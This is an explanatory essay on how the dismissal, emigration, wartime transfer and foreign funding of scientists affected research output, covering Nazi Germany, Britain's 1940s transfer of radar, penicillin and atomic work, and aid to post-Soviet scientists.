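Waldinger found that established scholars who stayed behind published about as much after their colleagues had gone as one would have expected if nobody had left. He had expected their work to suffer, and tested this in a 2012 article in the *Review of Economic Studies*. Clarivate, a company that sells citation data, reports the result in an interview with him, *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*.

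This can be true even though departments were still behind in 1980, because a department's output can fall without any of its remaining members publishing less. At first it falls because people are missing and their posts are empty. Later it falls because the people who fill those posts, and the posts of everyone else who retires, are not as good as the ones the department used to attract. By 1980 hardly anyone who had been a professor in 1933 was still working, so a department's output depended far more on whom it had hired since then than on what had happened to the colleagues who stayed.

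The evidence supports this explanation. The affected departments became smaller, but Waldinger found that their size accounted for only part of the decline. The quality of their hires fell permanently, especially where they had lost their best scientists. In an interview with Clarivate, he suggested that weakened departments may no longer have recognized good candidates, or that good candidates may no longer have wanted to come. It would be useful to know which, because a department that cannot judge candidates could ask outsiders to choose for it, whereas one that nobody wants to join has to offer something better. Fear of the regime would have kept people away from every German university, so it alone cannot explain why hiring suffered more in some departments than in others.

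Doctoral training also suffered. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed everyone who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. He measured each department's quality by how often other researchers cited its professors, and used the dismissals to separate the effect of good professors from the tendency of good students to seek them out. In 1933 and 1934 the government dismissed 41 mathematicians, or 18% of the total. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematics faculty, while some other departments lost nobody. The dismissed professors usually emigrated at once, so they could not keep supervising their students unofficially. The students had all finished their careers by the time of the study, so he could follow their whole working lives, in some cases into the 1980s.

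A fall of one standard deviation in a department's quality made its students 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal, 10 points less likely ever to become full professors, and 16 points less likely to write anything that another researcher would cite. It also reduced their lifetime citations by an average of 6.3, when the average student in the study received only about 11. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) adds that students whose supervisors had been highly cited suffered most.

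So the same event left established professors unharmed and damaged their students' careers. This makes sense if great mathematicians help the people around them mainly by getting them started. A professor of 50 already has problems to work on, a reputation, and friends in other cities to write to. A student of 24 needs somebody to suggest a worthwhile, solvable problem, notice when the proof is wrong, and write the letter that leads to a first job. This help is partly tacit knowledge and partly contacts.

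The student results cover only mathematics, and the studies of departments cover only physics, chemistry and mathematics. Medicine, law, history and the social sciences also lost many people. The damage in those fields may have been different, since a historian of Germany is harder to recruit from abroad than a chemist.

### What American chemistry gained

By 1944 more than 133,000 German Jewish émigrés had reached the United States, about 2,400 of them academics. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) uses chemistry patents to measure their effect on American invention, because chemists patent much of what they invent. Patents would have been a poor measure for physics, since the émigrés who worked on the atomic bomb produced secret knowledge and rarely patented it.

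The economists began with all 535 people who taught chemistry at German and Austrian universities around 1933. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them, of whom 26 later worked in the United States and another 26 in Britain. They then searched for every American patent that any of the 535 obtained between 1920 and 1970. These patents fell into 166 of the US patent office's technology classes, such as electrolysis. At least one émigré to the United States held a patent in 60 of the classes, while only other German and Austrian chemists held patents in the remaining 106.

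The economists compared the 60 classes with the 106 others because German chemists were active in both. Germans had led the world in chemistry, so fields where they were strong might have grown in America anyway. Comparing the 60 classes with the rest of American invention would therefore have been misleading. The economists counted patents by American inventors and left out those of the émigrés.

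| Patent classes | Patents by US inventors per class per year, before 1933 | After 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| 106 with patents only by other German chemists | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

The émigré classes gained about 108 more patents a year than the others. Part of this gain came from factors unrelated to émigrés, such as the age of a technology or worldwide advances in it. The economists could detect worldwide advances from patents by inventors in countries that had taken in no dismissed chemists. Controlling for such factors reduced the gain to 75 patents a year. The economists calculated a 31% rise by comparing this with the average of 241 in the other classes. Compared with the émigré classes' own starting point of 149, the rise would be about 50%, so 31% is the more cautious figure.

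The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow, in which case the growth would have attracted the émigrés and not the reverse. To deal with this, Moser and colleagues used an instrument, as Becker and colleagues did in their study of who escaped. They looked at where all the dismissed chemists, including those who never reached America, had held patents before 1933. A chemist in Berlin in 1928 was not choosing a topic with an eye to American industry in 1950. American inventors produced 57.8 more patents a year in these classes after 1933 than in the others. But a class of this kind was only 34 percentage points more likely than the rest to become an émigré class, so the effect of the émigrés themselves must be larger:

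57.8 ÷ 0.339 ≈ 170 extra patents per class per year

That is a rise of 71%, more than double the simple estimate. One reason for the gap may be that American employers steered the émigrés away from the most promising fields. Universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists more readily than organic chemists, and DuPont turned down Carl Neuberg, one of the founders of biochemistry, because he looked too Jewish. If émigrés ended up where American research was weak, the simple estimate would understate their contribution.

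The 71% may also be too high. The instrument is valid only if nothing other than the émigrés' arrival helped the dismissed chemists' old fields in America. But as many of these chemists went to Britain as to the United States, and American inventors could read what they published there. Some of the benefit that the calculation attributes to the émigrés in America could therefore have come from those in Britain.

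Both percentages reflect the work of many more people than a handful of professors. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés held American patents, and 75 extra patents a year in each of 60 classes comes to about 4,500 a year (counting a patent again for every class it belongs to). Thirteen people can hardly have inspired that many. Moser and colleagues point out that younger German chemists, who had not yet become professors, patented in the same fields. The professors' fields are therefore best seen as showing where a much larger group of refugees went to work.

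### Newcomers, the war and American growth

The extra patents came mostly from Americans who were new to the émigrés' fields, not from established inventors becoming more productive. Most of these newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes before, so this looks more like a real increase in invention than a shift of inventors from other branches of chemistry. People who shared a patent with an émigré became especially active in the émigrés' fields after 1940 and stayed active through the 1950s. Those collaborators' other co-inventors were still unusually productive in the 1960s.

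This matches what happened in Germany. Established scientists did not become less productive in Germany when great colleagues left, or more productive in America when those colleagues arrived. In both countries most of the lasting effect was on who entered the field afterward. The American case differs from that of the Soviet mathematicians, who competed with Americans for a limited number of posts. Industrial chemistry had more room to grow, since companies can hire more chemists when they see a profitable new field.

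The main reason for caution is that the growth came late. The difference between the émigré classes and the others was close to zero before 1933 and peaked in the 1950s and early 1960s. A delay would be expected if the émigrés worked through students and collaborators, but by then the United States had fought a world war and was funding research on a new scale. General growth cannot explain the result, because it would have raised patenting in all 166 classes, but growth that favored the émigrés' fields could explain some of it. For example, if wartime contracts went disproportionately into those fields, the estimate of the émigrés' effect would include the effect of that money. Patents from neutral or distant countries would not reveal this, since those countries had no such contracts.

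The result also weakens when Moser and colleagues allow for each class already growing or declining at its own rate before 1933. The yearly estimates become much less precise, and many are no longer statistically significant individually, although together they are still very unlikely to be due to chance. The estimates based on the dismissed chemists' old fields also become smaller. We can be fairly confident that the émigrés increased American chemical invention, but much less confident in the figure of 31%.

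The American gain can't be subtracted from the German loss, because the gain is measured in patents and the loss in papers. Germany's losses were least exceptional in chemistry. The largest transfer of scientific talent was probably in physics, where patents measure very little of what America gained.

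## Britain's wartime transfer of research to North America, 1940–1946

In the late summer of 1940, with France defeated and a German invasion likely, the British government began sending its research to North America, where scholars dismissed by the Nazis had been arriving one at a time. It did this partly to protect the research from conquest and bombing, but mainly because it needed factories and engineers, and its own were fully occupied with the war. Britain sent radar in 1940, penicillin in 1941 and part of its atomic program at the end of 1942, each on different terms.

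### Radar

Radar finds an aircraft or ship by sending out pulses of radio waves and timing the echo. The sets that British aircraft carried in 1940 used waves about 1.5 meters long, which spread in a broad beam. Much of the beam hit the ground, and the ground's echo hid any target farther away than the aircraft's altitude. A narrow beam of 10-centimeter waves would avoid this, but no existing vacuum tube could produce waves that short with enough power.

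John Randall and Henry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, solved the problem with the cavity magnetron. A heated rod runs through the middle of a copper block and gives off electrons. A voltage pulls the electrons outward toward the copper while a magnet bends their paths, so they circle the rod. As they pass the openings of cylindrical holes in the block, they set up electrical oscillations in the holes, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle makes it hum. The size of the holes determines the wavelength. *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age* (Brittain, 1985) dates the first successful test to February 21, 1940, when the device produced about 400 watts. It still needed a laboratory electromagnet. By the end of June, according to the engineering institution IET, staff at the General Electric Company in Wembley had turned it into a sealed tube that gave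 short, powerful pulses and worked with a permanent magnet.

Henry Tizard, a government science adviser, wanted to give the Americans Britain's technical secrets outright and rely on their manufacturing capacity. The United States was still neutral, and Winston Churchill at first opposed the idea. According to *Top Secret Exchange*, Oliver's (1996) review of David Zimmerman's history of the mission, many influential people thought German intelligence could easily learn American secrets and doubted that American know-how would help Britain much. Churchill gave way that summer, and in September the Tizard Mission brought over a magnetron and a metal box of papers on radar, jet engines, the proximity fuse and the possibility of an atomic bomb.

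On October 6 the magnetron produced 10 kilowatts at Bell Telephone Laboratories. That was about five times the power, at four times the frequency, of the tubes planned for an American radar set then in development. Bell had made several copies by mid-November. The US government's new defense research committee meanwhile set up the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to build radar sets around the device. The laboratory had about 30 physicists in December 1940 and nearly 4,000 staff by the end of the war. Its magnetrons went into more than 100 radar systems.

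This organization was a large part of the host's contribution. Japan had strong magnetron researchers, who published at least 35 papers between 1935 and 1940, but Brittain notes that the Japanese army and navy cooperated poorly and that the country had no central laboratory like MIT's.

Americans directed and paid for the Radiation Laboratory, and Britain had no veto over its work. But Britain lost little, because it had copied its research rather than moved it and had kept its own radar laboratories running. It also soon shared in the results. The Americans demonstrated their first 10-centimeter airborne set in Britain in August 1941. The United States continued to benefit after the war, and MIT News traces MIT's rise as a major federally funded research university to the mission.

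### Penicillin

By 1941 Howard Florey's team at Oxford had shown that penicillin, a substance made by a mold, could cure otherwise fatal infections. But they grew the mold on the surface of broth in bedpans, milk churns and food tins, and could hardly make enough for one patient. The American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* recounts that their first patient, a policeman, began to recover in February 1941 but died when the supply ran out.

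Florey thought large-scale production of penicillin was probably impossible in wartime Britain. That summer he and the biochemist Norman Heatley took the mold to the United States, with support from the Rockefeller Foundation. *The Discovery of Penicillin* reports that Heatley worried somebody might steal a vial and suggested smearing the mold on their coats. American contacts sent them to a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. They arrived on July 14, and the USDA Agricultural Research Service reports that work began the next day.

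Florey went on to visit drug companies while Heatley stayed to teach the Peoria staff what the Oxford team had learned. By November 26 Andrew Moyer, with Heatley's help, had raised the yield tenfold by feeding the mold corn-steep liquor, a by-product of processing corn. The laboratory also set out to grow the mold throughout large tanks of stirred, aerated liquid, so that output would depend on the tank's volume rather than its surface area. The Oxford strain produced only traces of penicillin under these conditions. A worldwide search found the best replacement on a moldy cantaloupe in a Peoria market, and other American laboratories used X-rays and ultraviolet light to produce higher-yielding mutants from it.

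The chemists at Peoria could move this fast because they had done similar work before. Bud (2011), in *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics*, shows that they had spent years growing molds in liquid to make gluconic acid, an industrial cleaner. They had learned much of this from German publications and from Konrad Bernhauer, a chemist in Prague. Bernhauer joined the SS in 1939, heard about the Oxford work, developed his own deep-tank process and eventually chaired Germany's penicillin committee. Germany had the expertise and some knowledge of the discovery, but it failed to produce the drug in quantity because its government gave the project little priority until it was too late.

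The American government pushed for more penicillin. In 1943 its War Production Board investigated more than 175 companies, chose 21 to make the drug, gave them priority for building materials, and decided where all of their penicillin went.

| Year | US penicillin output (billions of units) |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 21 |
| 1944 | 1,663 |
| 1945 | over 6,800 |
| 1949 | 133,229 |

HistoryNet gives slightly different totals for 1944 and 1945, but by either count penicillin output grew more than 300-fold in two years. The price of 100,000 units fell from $20 in 1943 to less than ten cents in 1949. British troops benefited along with American ones, but penicillin reached American pharmacies in March 1945 and went on sale to the British public only in June 1946.

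### Atomic research

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigré physicists at Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. A British committee known as MAUD concluded in July 1941 that such a bomb was feasible, and the government started a project under the code name Tube Alloys. Britain was then ahead of the United States. In October President Roosevelt proposed that the two countries coordinate their work or even run it jointly. The British replied coolly because they were confident of their lead and worried about how well the Americans would keep secrets.

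Britain lost its lead within a year. After the United States entered the war, it committed its army and heavy industry to building the bomb, on a scale Britain could not match. In July 1942 John Anderson, the minister responsible for Tube Alloys, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and recommended a merger. By then the Americans saw little need for one. In January 1943 they limited the exchange to information that the recipient could use in the current war. Britain was not building production plants, so it could expect to learn almost nothing about them. The Americans also suspected that the British wanted a commercial advantage in nuclear power, partly because the director of Tube Alloys came from the chemical company ICI.

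The restrictions harmed the Montreal Laboratory most. At the end of 1942 Britain had moved a reactor team there from Cambridge, including scientists who had escaped from France in 1940 with that country's stock of heavy water, which slows neutrons to help sustain a chain reaction. Canada's National Research Council ran the laboratory jointly with the British. The move was supposed to bring the team closer to American colleagues and materials, but when the exchange broke down the team had access to neither and could do little useful work for much of 1943. Britain had moved the working group itself rather than a copy of its knowledge, and the group depended on permission from a third country, the United States.

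Churchill and Roosevelt restored cooperation in the Quebec Agreement, which they signed in secret on August 19, 1943. The two countries agreed to pool their resources and never to use the bomb against each other. They also agreed not to use it against anyone else, or pass information to third parties, unless both consented. In return, Britain let the American president decide what industrial or commercial use Britain could make of atomic energy after the war.

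British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project, the American bomb program, and work in Britain shrank as they left. About 20 went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The Americans owned the plants and decided which parts of the project most of the British scientists could see. The Montreal team recovered in 1944, when the partners agreed to build a heavy-water reactor in Canada and John Cockcroft, a veteran of the Tizard Mission, took charge. The team started up a small reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, in September 1945, the first to operate outside the United States. Canada kept the laboratory, which had begun as a British one.

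On August 1, 1946, President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It barred the government from sharing information about atomic weapons with any foreign country, including Britain and Canada. Congress had passed it without seeing the Quebec Agreement, the secret promise between Roosevelt and Churchill that protected Britain's access only during the war. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such act if the senators had known of the agreement.

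### Why Britain had to send people

The drawings that went to America with the magnetron showed six holes, but when Bell's engineers X-rayed the device they found eight. The mission had to cable Eric Megaw, the tube expert at Wembley, who remembered that he had ordered a small batch with different numbers of holes and had not had time to amend the drawings. Bell copied the sample. Its engineers would have built a different device if they had received only the drawings, and they needed Megaw to tell them whether the extra holes in the sample were a mistake.

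Edward Bowen, who had led the development of airborne radar in Britain, came with the mission and stayed. According to Hanbury Brown, Minnett and White's *Edward George Bowen 1911-1991*, he wrote the first draft specification for the Radiation Laboratory's airborne set and was on board when it first flew, on March 27, 1941. He already knew which problems mattered in an aircraft at night. Heatley did something similar for penicillin. After Peoria he spent several months at the drug company Merck, where he introduced Oxford's method of measuring how much penicillin a sample contained. The method soon became the industry standard, which let laboratories compare their results.

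Someone also has to make sure people act on a report. Britain sent the MAUD findings to Washington in 1941 and heard almost nothing back. Mark Oliphant headed the Birmingham physics group that had produced both the magnetron and the Frisch–Peierls calculation. He flew to the United States that August and discovered that the official in charge had locked the findings in a safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant took the case directly to leading American physicists, and his lobbying helped turn a slow research program into a serious attempt to build a bomb.

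### Whether Britain gave away its lead

After the war many people in Britain believed that the country had handed penicillin to the Americans and, wrongly, that it was now paying royalties on its own discovery. In March 1946 the minister of supply told Parliament that Britain owed no royalties for the deep-tank process at a government plant near Liverpool (Hansard (1946)). It had paid an American firm a lump sum to help design the plant and advise on running it. Bud found the same pattern in private industry, where the British company Glaxo paid Merck about £500,000 in the decade to 1956, some 3% of its net profits, for unpatented manufacturing know-how. The government's reluctance to discuss payments probably helped the royalty story survive. When a member of Parliament asked about royalties in 1951, the chancellor declined to give a figure because it would reveal the affairs of individual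 companies (Hansard (1951)).

The complaint that Britain gave up a commercial lead has more merit, but it assumes that Britain could have used that lead. Bud judges that British industry had neither the will nor the competence to scale up penicillin quickly. The first British company to make it for Florey's team, Kemball Bishop, grew the mold in shallow trays and had no experience with deep tanks. In radar, secrecy would not have preserved a lead for long. In 1940, two Soviet engineers published a design for a magnetron that gave up to 300 watts at about 10 centimeters and, like Randall and Boot's, used cavities in a copper block. Their work apparently came too late to influence Randall and Boot, so the two groups had reached much the same device independently.

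The atomic case is harder to judge. Britain almost certainly could not have built a bomb before the war ended. It later took nearly six years in peacetime, even with the help of people who had worked at Los Alamos. But it could have asked for better terms. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, later wrote that without British interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima. Britain's influence was greatest in 1941, when Roosevelt offered something close to an equal partnership. Britain waited until it needed the Americans more than they needed it, and then gave up its freedom to develop atomic energy commercially. Its mistake was the delay rather than the transfer, though Congress might have overridden an earlier agreement too.

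### What Britain rebuilt

Britain had little to rebuild in radar because its laboratories had never stopped working on it. Rebuilding in penicillin took about three and a half years. By late 1944 or early 1945, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal, Glaxo and the Distillers Company were producing it in deep tanks of 5,000 to 10,000 gallons. Most other British producers adopted deep tanks after the war. In 1949 the government founded the National Research Development Corporation to develop inventions from publicly funded research. *Reflecting on Fleming's caveat* describes this as ostensibly a response to the loss of penicillin rights. The corporation later required companies developing cephalosporins, another family of antibiotics, to share their findings with its other licensees.

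Atomic weapons cost far more. In January 1947 a small group of ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb. William Penney, who had been at Los Alamos, led the design, and Cockcroft came back from Canada to run the new research establishment at Harwell. They could still use what they had learned in North America, even though the McMahon Act restricted what American officials could tell them. But the Americans had kept most British scientists away from the reactors that made plutonium, so Britain had to develop its own production reactors and chemical plants, drawing partly on the work in Canada. By the time Churchill returned to office in October 1951, the government had spent about £100 million on the project, some 200 times what Glaxo paid Merck over a decade, largely without Parliament's knowledge.

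Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952, but had only 10 bombs in 1955 and 14 in 1956, so the Royal Air Force arranged to use American bombs until Britain had enough of its own. Full cooperation returned only with a treaty in July 1958, twelve years after the McMahon Act. By then Britain again had research to offer, having carried out its first successful hydrogen bomb test eight months earlier.

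## Keeping scientists at work after the Soviet collapse

After the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, foreign donors paid its scientists to keep working where they were, whereas Britain had sent its research abroad to keep it going. The Soviet scientists needed support because the state that employed them had disappeared and its successors stopped paying for most of their work, not because anyone had purged them or bombed their laboratories.

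### The fall in money and people

In the late 1980s, about 97% of funding for Soviet science came from the central budget. *Russian Basic Science After Ten Years of Transition and Foreign Support* (Dezhina and Graham, 2002) reports that Russia's allocations for civilian science fell from 1.03% of national product in 1991 to 0.54% in 1992 and 0.32% in 1999, while national product itself was shrinking. Military research, which had taken about three-quarters of all Soviet research resources, also quickly lost support.

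Institute directors protected salaries by cutting research and equipment. At the Ioffe Institute, a leading physics institute in St. Petersburg, salaries rose from 25% of spending in 1991 to 65% in 1995, according to the National Academies. Research and equipment fell from 40–50% to 5–7%, while utilities and other infrastructure rose from 2–3% to 25%. Pay collapsed anyway, and some scientists in the former Soviet republics earned $7 a month when the average wage in Russia was about $26. Inflation had also wiped out their savings.

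By 1998 Russian research organizations employed 44% as many people as in 1990. Emigrants were a small part of this loss, although "brain drain" was what Western governments worried about most. Estimates of how many researchers went abroad between 1993 and 1996 range from 7,000 to 40,000. Russia's science ministry counted about 2,000 permanent departures a year from 1991 to 1996, excluding people who left on contracts. Ina Ganguli's *Does Immigration Help Diffuse Knowledge* (2014) reports US census data suggesting that nearly 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States alone during the 1990s. The ministry's count therefore looks low, though the census category is probably broader than the ministry's.

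Dezhina and Graham cite an estimate that in 1992 and 1993, the peak years of emigration, ten researchers took up other work inside Russia for each one who went abroad. Only 20 to 40% of the emigrants from those years stayed in science. On these figures, of every 110 people who left Russian research, ten emigrated and only two to four of those continued in research. By headcount, nearly all of Russia's loss was therefore also a loss to science worldwide.

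The world's loss was smaller when counted in papers, because the emigrants were unusually good. Ganguli compared more than 15,000 Russian scientists in *Who Leaves and Who Stays* and found that those who left were younger and more productive than those who stayed. The ten-to-one ratio is also rough, because institutes kept "ghost members" on their staff lists who earned their living elsewhere, and nobody knew exactly who was still a scientist. Still, the young were clearly leaving fastest. The share of researchers under 40 fell from a third in 1994 to about a quarter in 1998.

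### The International Science Foundation

The first help came from scientific societies. The American Physical Society gave out 2,600 grants totaling $1.3 million. There was no legal way to transfer money at first, so visiting scientists carried cash into the country and distributed it at conferences.

On December 9, 1992, the financier George Soros announced a much larger effort, the International Science Foundation (ISF), with $100 million of his own money to spend over two years. According to Physics Today, Soros told reporters that this equaled 20% of Russia's annual science budget at the exchange rate at the time, a share that was so large partly because the ruble was weak.

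ISF began with emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary for a scientist. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) describes the rules, which were simple because Soros wanted the money out quickly. Applicants had to have published three articles since 1988 in international journals or in Soviet journals on an approved list. They also had to have earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and worked abroad for no more than three months of that year, and they had to promise to spend most of 1993 on research. Every applicant who met these conditions got the money, and only four months passed between the announcement and the payments. ISF then ranked the recipients by the standing of the journals they had published in and gave about 2,000 of the best another $1,000 each to divide among their teams, which could not include their superiors or close relatives.

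The 2017 version of *Saving Soviet Science* reports that more than 28,000 scientists received the individual grants. On that count, the two kinds of emergency grant cost only about $16 million in total.

Most of the money went into later programs, above all competitive research grants. American scientific societies and more than 200 American and European scientists reviewed the proposals (Webb, *Societies Aid In Large Scale Effort To Support Russian Science*). One round was due to fund about 900 projects with $45 million to $50 million, or just over $50,000 each. Grants ranged from $10,000 to $100,000, according to the Moscow Times' *U.S. Will Not Fund Soros Project*. ISF funded more than 3,500 long-term projects, according to its own page, *International Science Foundation*. It also paid for journals, conference travel and telecommunications.

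Dezhina and Graham put ISF's total support for basic research at about $130 million, while Ganguli reports more than $250 million. The larger figure may include Soros's separate program for science teachers and students, which spent $109.5 million between 1994 and 2000. ISF was briefly a major funder, supplying about 13% of all spending on basic research in Russia in 1994 and 1995.

### What $500 did

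In its haste, ISF set an arbitrary cutoff for its small grants of three papers since 1988. Ganguli measured what the grants achieved by comparing scientists just above and just below that cutoff. Simply comparing scientists with and without grants would have been misleading, because better scientists usually win more grants.

Two physicists of about the same age in Moscow might each have had two papers from 1992 and one from a few years earlier. If the earlier paper came out in 1988, the physicist qualified for the grant, but 1987 was too early. Neither could have known at the time that the date would matter, so any later difference across many such pairs is probably due to the money. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

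The line did not separate recipients from the rest perfectly. Many eligible scientists never applied, and errors in matching names put a few recipients on the wrong side. Crossing it raised the share of scientists with a grant by only about 15 percentage points, so the difference in output has to be scaled up:

effect of a grant = jump in papers ÷ jump in share with a grant = 0.4 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.7 papers

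This covers 1994 to 1997. The full regression, which also accounts for how long each person had been publishing, gives a more conservative estimate of 1.9.

| Outcome | Scientists just below the line | Estimated effect of a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | +1.9 |
| Papers, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | +2.9 (weakly significant) |
| Still publishing, 1994–1997 | 60% | +8 points (not significant) |
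| Still publishing, 1998–2002 | 50% | +41 points |
| Emigrated after 1993, among those still publishing | 10% | −12 points (not significant) |

A single $500 payment more than doubled these scientists' output over the following nine years, at a cost of about $100 per extra paper. The 2017 version reaches the same conclusion about output and finds that the effects lasted.

The grant had no clear effect on who was still publishing in the first few years but a large effect later, which publication delays could explain. Ganguli counted anyone with at least one paper as still in science, and somebody who gave up research in 1993 might still have had a paper in press.

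The effect was strongest outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other jobs and donors to turn to. In Moscow the grant had no detectable effect on staying in science, but it seems to have reduced emigration by 32 percentage points among those who kept publishing. That number is hard to take literally, since only about 10% of all scientists just below the line emigrated. The estimates involve dividing by a small share, which magnifies any error in the data, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

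Ganguli tested the method by setting a false cutoff at four papers, where scientists on both sides were eligible for a grant, and found no jump in output. Ganguli also compared the 543 scientists who just qualified with the 386 who just missed. In this comparison, eligibility raised yearly output by 20%, or by 37% outside Moscow. These estimates understate the effect of the grants, because only about a quarter of the eligible scientists had received one, but the 20% estimate is only weakly statistically significant.

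One year's pay could make a lasting difference because it carried recipients through the worst year. Many spent it on food and rent, and those still at work when conditions improved had not lost touch with their field. Other funders may also have taken the grant as a sign of quality, which would have helped recipients win more money later. To the extent that this happened, some of their gain came at the expense of scientists who had narrowly missed the grant, and research as a whole gained less than the estimates imply.

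Ganguli matched winners of the team grants with similar scientists who had scored slightly lower, and found that the winners published about 8% more. They were also 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate, perhaps because they stayed productive enough for foreign universities to want them. Junior coauthors of the winners were more likely to be publishing in 1994–1997, but not afterward.

Recipients grew skeptical that ISF could stop emigration. In 1995, almost a quarter of those surveyed thought it had prevented brain drain. By 1998, Dezhina and Graham report, nearly all thought it could only delay departures, since even the larger grants lasted two years at most and could not buy expensive equipment. This is compatible with Ganguli's results. The small grants helped mainly by keeping people in science, and the loss of people from science was a larger problem than emigration.

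### Paying weapons scientists

Governments were slower than Soros and had a different aim, which was to keep unpaid experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from selling their skills to countries such as Iran, Iraq and North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow. A year later the United States, Canada, Sweden and Ukraine agreed to set up a similar center in Kyiv. The centers began funding civilian projects in 1994 and 1995.

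GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains how the centers worked. A team of scientists proposed a project, such as research on cancer drugs or nuclear safety, and their own government had to approve it. American officials then checked the science and looked for military uses. They rejected a proposal for a rocket that would launch several satellites at once, because it could also launch several warheads. The United States would fund a project alone only if senior weapons scientists made up at least half of the team. The centers paid scientists directly into their bank accounts. Senior scientists received $20 to $22 a day, compared with an average wage of about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine.

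By March 2001, donors had put $328.5 million into projects at the two centers, nearly half of it from the United States. About 21,000 senior weapons scientists had taken part. Estimates of how many the Soviet Union had when it collapsed range from 30,000 to 75,000, so the centers had reached between 28% and 70% of them.

The US Civilian Research and Development Foundation (CRDF) aimed both to save science and to prevent the spread of weapons. It grew out of a $5 million gift from Soros to the US National Science Foundation and supported joint projects by American and former Soviet scientists for up to two years. Between 1995 and 1997 it made 281 awards, averaging between $30,000 and $70,000 depending on the field. According to CRDF, more than half of its research grants in 2001 included former weapons scientists.

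### Who got the money

GAO's auditors examined 35 projects and found that the centers were following their own monitoring rules. The worst violation that officials in Kyiv could recall was by a scientist who had charged for time spent in the hospital and then paid the money back. But the rules covered only the hours scientists spent on the projects. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, almost half worked on them for 50 days or fewer, and only 207 worked 200 days or more. The agreements did not bar them from spending the rest of the year on weapons research for their institutes. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defense ministry never submitted a proposal.

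Fifty days of part-time work at $20 a day paid $1,000, as much as the average Russian earned in 250 working days. That could keep a family out of poverty, so working part-time was not necessarily a sign of failure. But it was weaker evidence that anyone had moved to civilian research for good.

The US Department of Energy ran a parallel program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which sent its payments through the two centers and CRDF. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) was much harsher about this program. GAO obtained complete payment records for 97 projects with 6,453 participants, and 54% of the participants claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction. The projects were not a random sample, so that percentage may not hold for the whole program. About 15% of the participants were born in 1970 or later and were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons. The department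 had reviewed the backgrounds of 18 people for a Ukrainian project to develop straw-fired boilers, but only five of them were among the 24 people eventually paid. It also reported 350 new jobs at a Russian institute whose officials knew of only 160, most of them part-time.

Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that the money helped them recruit and keep young scientists who might otherwise have emigrated. This departed from the program's purpose of containing weapons knowledge, as the auditors noted, but it helped preserve research capacity because the institutes were short of young scientists. Supporting the institutes also had a security drawback. Some that received aid supplied technology and expertise for Russia's construction of a nuclear power plant at Bushehr in Iran, and Arnaudo reports in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that some lawmakers asked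 whether the program was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear work.

Nobody has shown how many scientists would have sold their skills without these programs. Ganguli cites a survey of Russian scientists in 2002 and 2003, by Deborah Ball and Theodore Gerber, which suggested that Western assistance made scientists less likely to work for hostile states or terrorists. But scientists have reasons to give reassuring answers. In November 2001, GAO told Congress in testimony also titled *Weapons of Mass Destruction* that it is inherently difficult to judge how aid affects people's motives. The science centers also chose recipients case by case, for good reasons, so they left no natural comparison group like the one created by ISF's crude selection rule.

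### Competition for American posts

The scientists who did emigrate looked like a clear gain for the countries that received them, but in mathematics they also competed with local researchers. About 30% of the émigré Soviet mathematicians settled in the United States. Borjas and Doran measured the effect by comparing Americans who worked in typically Soviet fields with Americans who did not. Their equation takes the form

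Papers_it = φ_i + φ_t + g(X_it) + θ · (Post_t · Overlap_i) + ε_it

where Papers_it is the number of papers that mathematician i published in year t, φ_i and φ_t take out lasting differences between people and changes that affected everybody in a given year, and g(X_it) allows for experience. Post_t is 1 from 1992 onward and 0 before, Overlap_i measures how closely person i's research matched that of the Soviets, and ε_it is whatever remains. The coefficient θ is therefore the change in output after 1992 for Americans in Soviet-style fields, compared with other Americans.

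American mathematicians whose fields overlapped with those of the Soviet newcomers published less. According to teaching notes on the study from MIT OpenCourseWare, they lost 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, which is about a third of what the average American mathematician in the study published. They also became less likely to write exceptionally successful papers. They were the people best placed to use the newcomers' ideas, but any benefit from those ideas was too small to make up for the added competition.

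When the number of posts is fixed, paying scientists to stay can therefore save more research than moving them. Suppose a mathematician in Novosibirsk and one in America each write two papers a year. If the Russian takes the American's post and the American gives up mathematics, the pair produces two papers a year. If a donor pays the Russian to stay, and bad conditions halve the Russian's output, the pair produces three. Scientists who are paid to stay don't take anyone else's job, because they already have posts and lack only salaries.

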